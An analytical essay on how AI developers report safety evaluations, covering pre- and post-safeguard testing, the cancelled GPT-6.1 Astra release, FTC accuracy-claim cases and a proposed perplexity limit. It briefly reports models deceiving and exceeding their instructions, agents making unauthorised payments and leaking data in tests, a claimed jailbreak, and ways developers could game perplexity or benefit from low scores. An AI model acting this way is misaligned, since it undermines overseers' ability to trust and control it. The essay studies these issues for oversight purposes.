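A model may score low on a test of whether it gives dangerous help because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to share it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that companies should report results both before and after they add safeguards. The result without safeguards estimates what an attacker could gain by getting around them or stealing the model. The result with safeguards shows how hard it is to get around them. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published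 both for its o1 model, while Anthropic had published only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5 and Google only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

The researchers illustrated the argument with four models. On questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have missed that GPT-4o complied far more often than o1. The compliance test alone would have missed that o1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini, so a stolen copy of o1 would probably be more useful to an attacker. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions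 instead. They also describe their risk thresholds as arbitrary.

OpenAI's results for Astra show why it is useful to report tests of a model both with and without the instructions it has in the released product. In simulated office work without those instructions, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of tests and Astra in 3.4%. Users get a version with standing instructions about when to ask for approval, which lowered the rates to 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the instructions but less than three times Astra's with them, so the improvement for users was smaller than the difference between the models alone. The instructions made little difference to Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them. A company that needs to prevent leaks would therefore need a different safeguard.

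### Why a failed test can be enough

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Jackson, Saachi Jain, who is OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

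OpenAI could reasonably act on these tests even though passing them would not have shown that the model was safe. One clear case of deception proves that a model can deceive, but a test without any shows only that the model did not deceive in that test. For example, suppose an unsafe model fails a set of tests half the time and a safe one fails 5% of the time. An assessor who initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should be 91% confident that it is unsafe if it fails, but only 66% confident that it is safe if it passes.

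The asymmetry between passing and failing depends on the test raising few false alarms. If safe models also failed half the time, a failure would be weak evidence that a model is unsafe. A failed component test does not prove that the complete system would cause harm, because other safeguards might compensate. But the developer has to make the case for release, so after a failure it would need evidence that those safeguards do compensate.

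A pass is weaker evidence of safety when it follows repeated attempts. Jackson reports that OpenAI plans to build future versions on the same base model while it works on the faults. Under the invented numbers, if three revisions left an unsafe model just as unsafe and each had an independent chance of passing, at least one would pass 87.5% of the time. OpenAI can guard against this by testing the final version with tests it didn't use to guide the revisions. It did something similar for GPT-6 Astra by writing several of the alignment tests after training had finished.

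Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel the release but objects that the company made the decision itself. Cancelling a release is expensive, and a competitor under the same pressure might decide differently. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, which outsiders could not have learned from a series of passes. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's standard for release is high enough, since GPT-6 Astra had met that standard a few weeks before the AI Security Institute published its findings.

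### The companies' reasons

Companies have reasons for publishing less than critics want. A detailed account of a biology test could reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and publishing the questions lets future models train on the answers. Elicitation methods may help attackers or have commercial value. Reed and colleagues accept these concerns, but point out that a company can publish one question with the sensitive parts removed and show the rest to an independent reviewer, who confirms in public that the testing was sound. Companies can get credit for this under the STREAM standard. These concerns also do not explain why DeepMind left out human scores that other researchers had already published.

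Companies also argue that critics judge one safeguard as if it were the only one. Anthropic calls its classifiers "one piece in a broader set of safeguards" that includes access controls, training and later review of how people use the model. It set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block more borderline requests than those for earlier models, and accepted more false alarms. Layering safeguards is a sound way to build a system, and a critic who finds a way past one classifier has not shown that the system is unsafe. But the existence of several layers does not show that they work together, and a company cannot persuade outsiders with results it has not published.

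Whether a model has been jailbroken can depend on how the company defines a jailbreak, as a dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows. A hacker claimed to have extracted useful information on sensitive subjects from the model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. This definition tracks harm more closely than one that counts any alarming text. But to judge Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" in the later Fable 5.1, readers need to know what would have counted as one and whether the company decided that before it looked.

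The remaining defence is that release decisions rest on judgement as well as scores. No single test is reliable enough to decide a release, and a fixed threshold could force a bad decision if a test is flawed. Reed and colleagues agree that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but ask them to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk, without committing to act on it. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. If companies also explained how the results combine, outsiders could see when a company had set aside a worrying score and ask why.

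## Rules and penalties for claims about accuracy and safety

Regulators can demand the evidence behind a score in a company report. In the United States, the main rule is an old one about advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against deceptive business practices, and it treats a performance claim as deceptive if the claim is false or misleading, or if the company lacked evidence for it at the time. The agency can therefore act against a company that had no good reason to call its product accurate, without having to prove that the product is inaccurate.

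The table shows three FTC cases and one that the Texas attorney general brought under state law.

| Company and product | Claim | Evidence the company had | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners (2024) | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | An outside test that Evolv had helped to design and edit | No misleading claims, and some schools could cancel their contracts |
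| IntelliVision, face recognition (2024) | Among the most accurate on the market, with "zero gender or racial bias" | Government tests that contradicted both claims | No misleading claims about accuracy or bias |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records (2024) | Fewer than 1 "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | Its own measurements | Must explain how it calculates any published metric |
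| Workado, detection of AI-written text (2025) | 98.3% accurate | Other people's tests on academic text | No claims about performance without reliable evidence |

All four companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. IntelliVision and Evolv allegedly made false claims. Workado's score was probably correct, but the company claimed more than the score supported. The Pieces case is harder to classify, but the main doubt is whether the company's metric measured the right property.

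### Claims that the company's own evidence contradicted

IntelliVision's parent company built its software into home security products that residents open by scanning their faces. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, IntelliVision sent its algorithms to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023. At the end of 2023, they were outside the top 100 on the false non-match rate, the share of genuine users whom the software fails to recognise. Error rates also differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those pictures.

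A better ranking would not have shown that the products were secure. Letting in a stranger (a false match) is a different error from locking out a resident (a false non-match). NIST has found that many algorithms produce more false matches for women than for men, and more for East Asian and African faces than for Eastern European ones, so a product with a good average could still leave some households much less secure than others.

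IntelliVision also claimed that its system "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". The FTC alleged that the company's tests were not sufficient to support this claim. No number of tests could have proved it, because an attacker might prepare a better photo than any the testers had tried. The FTC has since finalized its order against the company.

Evolv made a similarly absolute claim to schools, which made up half of its business. The FTC says a student was stabbed in October 2022 with a seven-inch knife that Evolv's scanners had reportedly missed. School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of the students without weapons set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take more than four hours of staff time, although Evolv had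 promised to cut labour costs by 70%.

Evolv's promises to detect weapons and to limit false alarms conflict, because a more sensitive scanner flags more laptops as well as more knives. A seller could measure detection at the highest sensitivity and false alarms at the lowest, then quote two true figures that no school could get at the same time. Buyers need both figures for the same setting.

Evolv also presented a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as "fully independent" confirmation. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report. A report edited like this is weak evidence, since it would look favourable whether or not the scanners worked. According to PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered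 Weapon Detector*, Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. The order covers what Evolv may say about its scanners, and schools can keep using them.

### An error rate with no agreed unit

Pieces Technologies supplied at least four large Texas hospitals with software that summarises patients' records for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Hallucinations are incorrect or misleading outputs. The Texas Attorney General's Office called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). It did not publish a corrected rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figure was wrong or by how much.

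As the state quotes it, the advertised rate could be per summary or per statement, and it would be hard to verify either way. If it is per summary, the 3/n rule requires 300,000 summaries without a severe error, and a clinician who took five minutes to check each one against the patient's record would need 25,000 hours. If it is per statement and a summary contains 20 statements, as many as 1 summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error.

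The meaning of a severe error rate depends on the definition of "severe" as much as on the unit. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* quotes Pieces as saying that it sorted errors with an independently developed classification, and that the industry has no standard one. Leaving an allergy out of a summary might count as a minor error under one scheme and a severe one under another. Counting only severe errors is sensible, but the hospital has to know how the supplier defined them.

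The settlement requires Pieces, for five years, to disclose what any published metric means and how it calculated the result, and to tell customers about known limitations and risks to patients. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces can choose outside verification instead of the disclosures about its metrics. Pieces paid no fine and denied any wrongdoing. It also objected that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates, while the state's announcement accused it of misleading hospitals about "accuracy and safety". The objection has some force, because an error rate for summaries doesn't measure patient safety, which also depends on whether doctors check the record. The state's announcement moved from one to the other without explanation.

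### A score from a different kind of text

Workado's claim that its AI-text detector was 98.3% accurate was based on a real test. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* explains that students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and had published their results. Workado sold the detector mainly for checking marketing copy and other plain text, and said it also worked on text from other AI models, but ran no tests of its own on either kind of text.

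The students' results already showed the problem. On text that was not academic, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text. The FTC compared this to a coin toss, which is slightly unfair. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones:

(53.2% + 95.8%) / 2 = 74.5%

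The 53% is close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The single figure of 98.3% did not serve marketers or students, who need different figures. A marketer who wants to know whether readers will recognise AI-written copy needs the 53% figure. A student whose teacher uses the detector needs the 96% figure, and even that would mean false accusations against about 42 of every 1,000 honest students.

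The order does more than ban false statements, and it applies to anything Workado sells for detecting AI-made text, images or video. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company's evidence has to be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". The proposed terms, which run for 20 years, also required Workado to post a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim. Customers could have spotted the fault in the 98.3% claim themselves if they had been told that the figure came from tests on research abstracts.

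None of the four cases was about a company using a sound component score as proof that a whole system was safe. Workado's test conditions did not match how its product was used, but the company made no claim about the safety of a larger system. A safety claim based on a sound component score is harder to pursue as false advertising, because "safe" is vaguer than "98.3% accurate" and the company can defend every number it cites.

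### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC has kept bringing cases about exaggerated claims but has narrowed its approach. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 such cases since 2024. The latest, from May 2026, was against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, which had sold advertising based on an AI tool that supposedly listened to conversations through people's devices. The FTC said the tool did not exist and the firms were reselling email lists. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August, and the firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total.

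*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. The agency now holds that the possibility of misuse does not make a tool unlawful. But in July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that a company may be deceiving customers if it misrepresents how likely its AI is to give inaccurate answers. The statement would apply to a company that published a misleading error rate, but not to one that published no error rate.

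The financial risk of a first offence is often small. Evolv paid nothing, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the FTC can't obtain money under the provision it used against Evolv. Ferguson thought that even letting schools cancel their contracts was at the limit of the agency's powers. DLA Piper points out that if Cox had refused to settle, the FTC would have had to win an administrative case and then sue in federal court to recover money. A company that expects to gain more from a claim than it would lose in a settlement has little financial reason to check the evidence first.

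### What certification rules ask of a metric

Advertising law applies once a company has made a claim, while certification rules and safety standards can require evidence before a product goes into use. They could therefore also require manufacturers to derive the score a component needs from a safety target, as Pai did for the aircraft alert. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on machine learning. Two voluntary documents cover other products: ISO/PAS 8800 applies to road vehicles with AI, and UL 4600 applies to autonomous products. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy and robustness in systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some medical devices.

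| Document | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | A safety assessment, suitable performance metrics, and evidence that the results will hold on new data | Second issue published in 2024, with a formal proposal put out for comment in November 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI part that follow from those for the vehicle, and an argument that the part meets them | Voluntary specification, published in December 2024 |
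| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole product, with indicators that the maker monitors in use | Voluntary standard, third edition published in 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, with accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Law since 2024, originally due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |

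None of them prescribes a calculation like Pai's. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest, because it calls for engineers to trace a requirement on the AI back to the vehicle. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, lists what a safety case has to address but sets no pass mark. It also calls for the maker to keep checking whether the case's assumptions hold on the road. EASA expects applicants to choose and justify metrics that suit their application.

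Leaving the number open makes sense because the recall a sign detector needs depends on the number of images per sign, the rule for combining them and the pilot's role. A fixed figure would be too strict for some aircraft and too lenient for others. A figure in official guidance can also replace the analysis, as the 93% from the AMLAS guidance did in the SMIRK safety case.

The drawback is that a manufacturer can choose a metric its product already passes, and the assessor has to notice. This is especially easy under Article 15. The supplier of a sepsis model could truthfully declare an AUROC of 0.83 in its instructions, but a nurse couldn't tell from that how many alerts to expect. Article 9 of the Act is more useful because it requires suppliers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. An assessor could ask why a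 threshold suits the purpose, and a good answer would need something like Pai's derivation. Cars and aircraft largely fall outside both articles because the EU regulates them under separate laws.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

Laws on frontier AI deal more directly with what developers say about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how the developers manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

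SB 53's ban is limited to statements about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Overstating how well a filter stops bad medical advice would fall under ordinary consumer law. SB 53 also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research would probably be exempt. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The FTC's rule is stricter because it requires advertisers to have evidence even for claims they sincerely believe.

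New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It too lets the state attorney general sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model that could pose systemic risks, a developer that has signed the chapter on those risks sends a report to the European AI Office. In the report, the developer has to justify why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also has to include random samples of test inputs and outputs.

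These are close to the items that Reed and colleagues found missing from companies' public reports. The public gains less than the regulator, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the developer may need to publish only a summary. The code also lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office could question a lenient target backed by a well-documented argument, but the code gives no figure to compare the target with.

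In an early complaint under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework.

States have also sued OpenAI over broader claims. In June 2026, Florida accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of hiding serious risks and ignoring safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Arizona's suit also concerns what the company told people about ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*).

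California followed in November with a suit over cybersecurity incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the accusation as one of "deceptive safety claims". These allegations go further than the FTC's cases about scores. If California can prove that the testing itself endangered people, accurate figures about the finished model would not be a defense to that part of the case.

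### Perplexity as a limit on AI

A different proposal would use a metric to restrict the models themselves. The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, which was the idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

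Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better, and perfect prediction scores 1. (Real models predict pieces of words, so companies would have to agree on the unit.)

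The measure has practical advantages. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can quickly calculate it on fresh text, without judging whether an answer is good or harmful. It also tends to improve steadily as developers train larger models on more data, so a company could see a limit approaching. The proposal uses the score to decide when a company owes the others a safety argument, rather than treating a high perplexity as proof of safety, so a rough measure might be enough if it put models in about the right order.

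Jared Kaplan of Anthropic doubted that a limit on perplexity would hold back capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan shared Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. A model can become far more useful through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for completing tasks, or through better tools and more time to reason. None of these has to improve its prediction of ordinary text, which is what perplexity measures. Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, so capability could keep rising while the score stayed within the limit.

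Kaplan's other objection is that the measure is easy to game. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 0.8 every time, which gives a perplexity of 1.25. Its developer could flatten the probabilities so that the right word gets 0.4 and many others share the rest. The perplexity would double to 2.5, but the right word would still be the most likely, so a program that always chose the most likely word would write the same text. An inspector with full access could probably undo a trick this simple. It would be harder to detect that a developer had excluded the kind of text used in the test from the training data.

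Companies could also test what a model can do with tools, which would answer part of the first objection. But under a limit, a developer benefits when its model scores badly, so outside testers would have to run those tests, with enough time and access to draw out the model's full ability. Perplexity was attractive mainly because it seemed to make such testing unnecessary.
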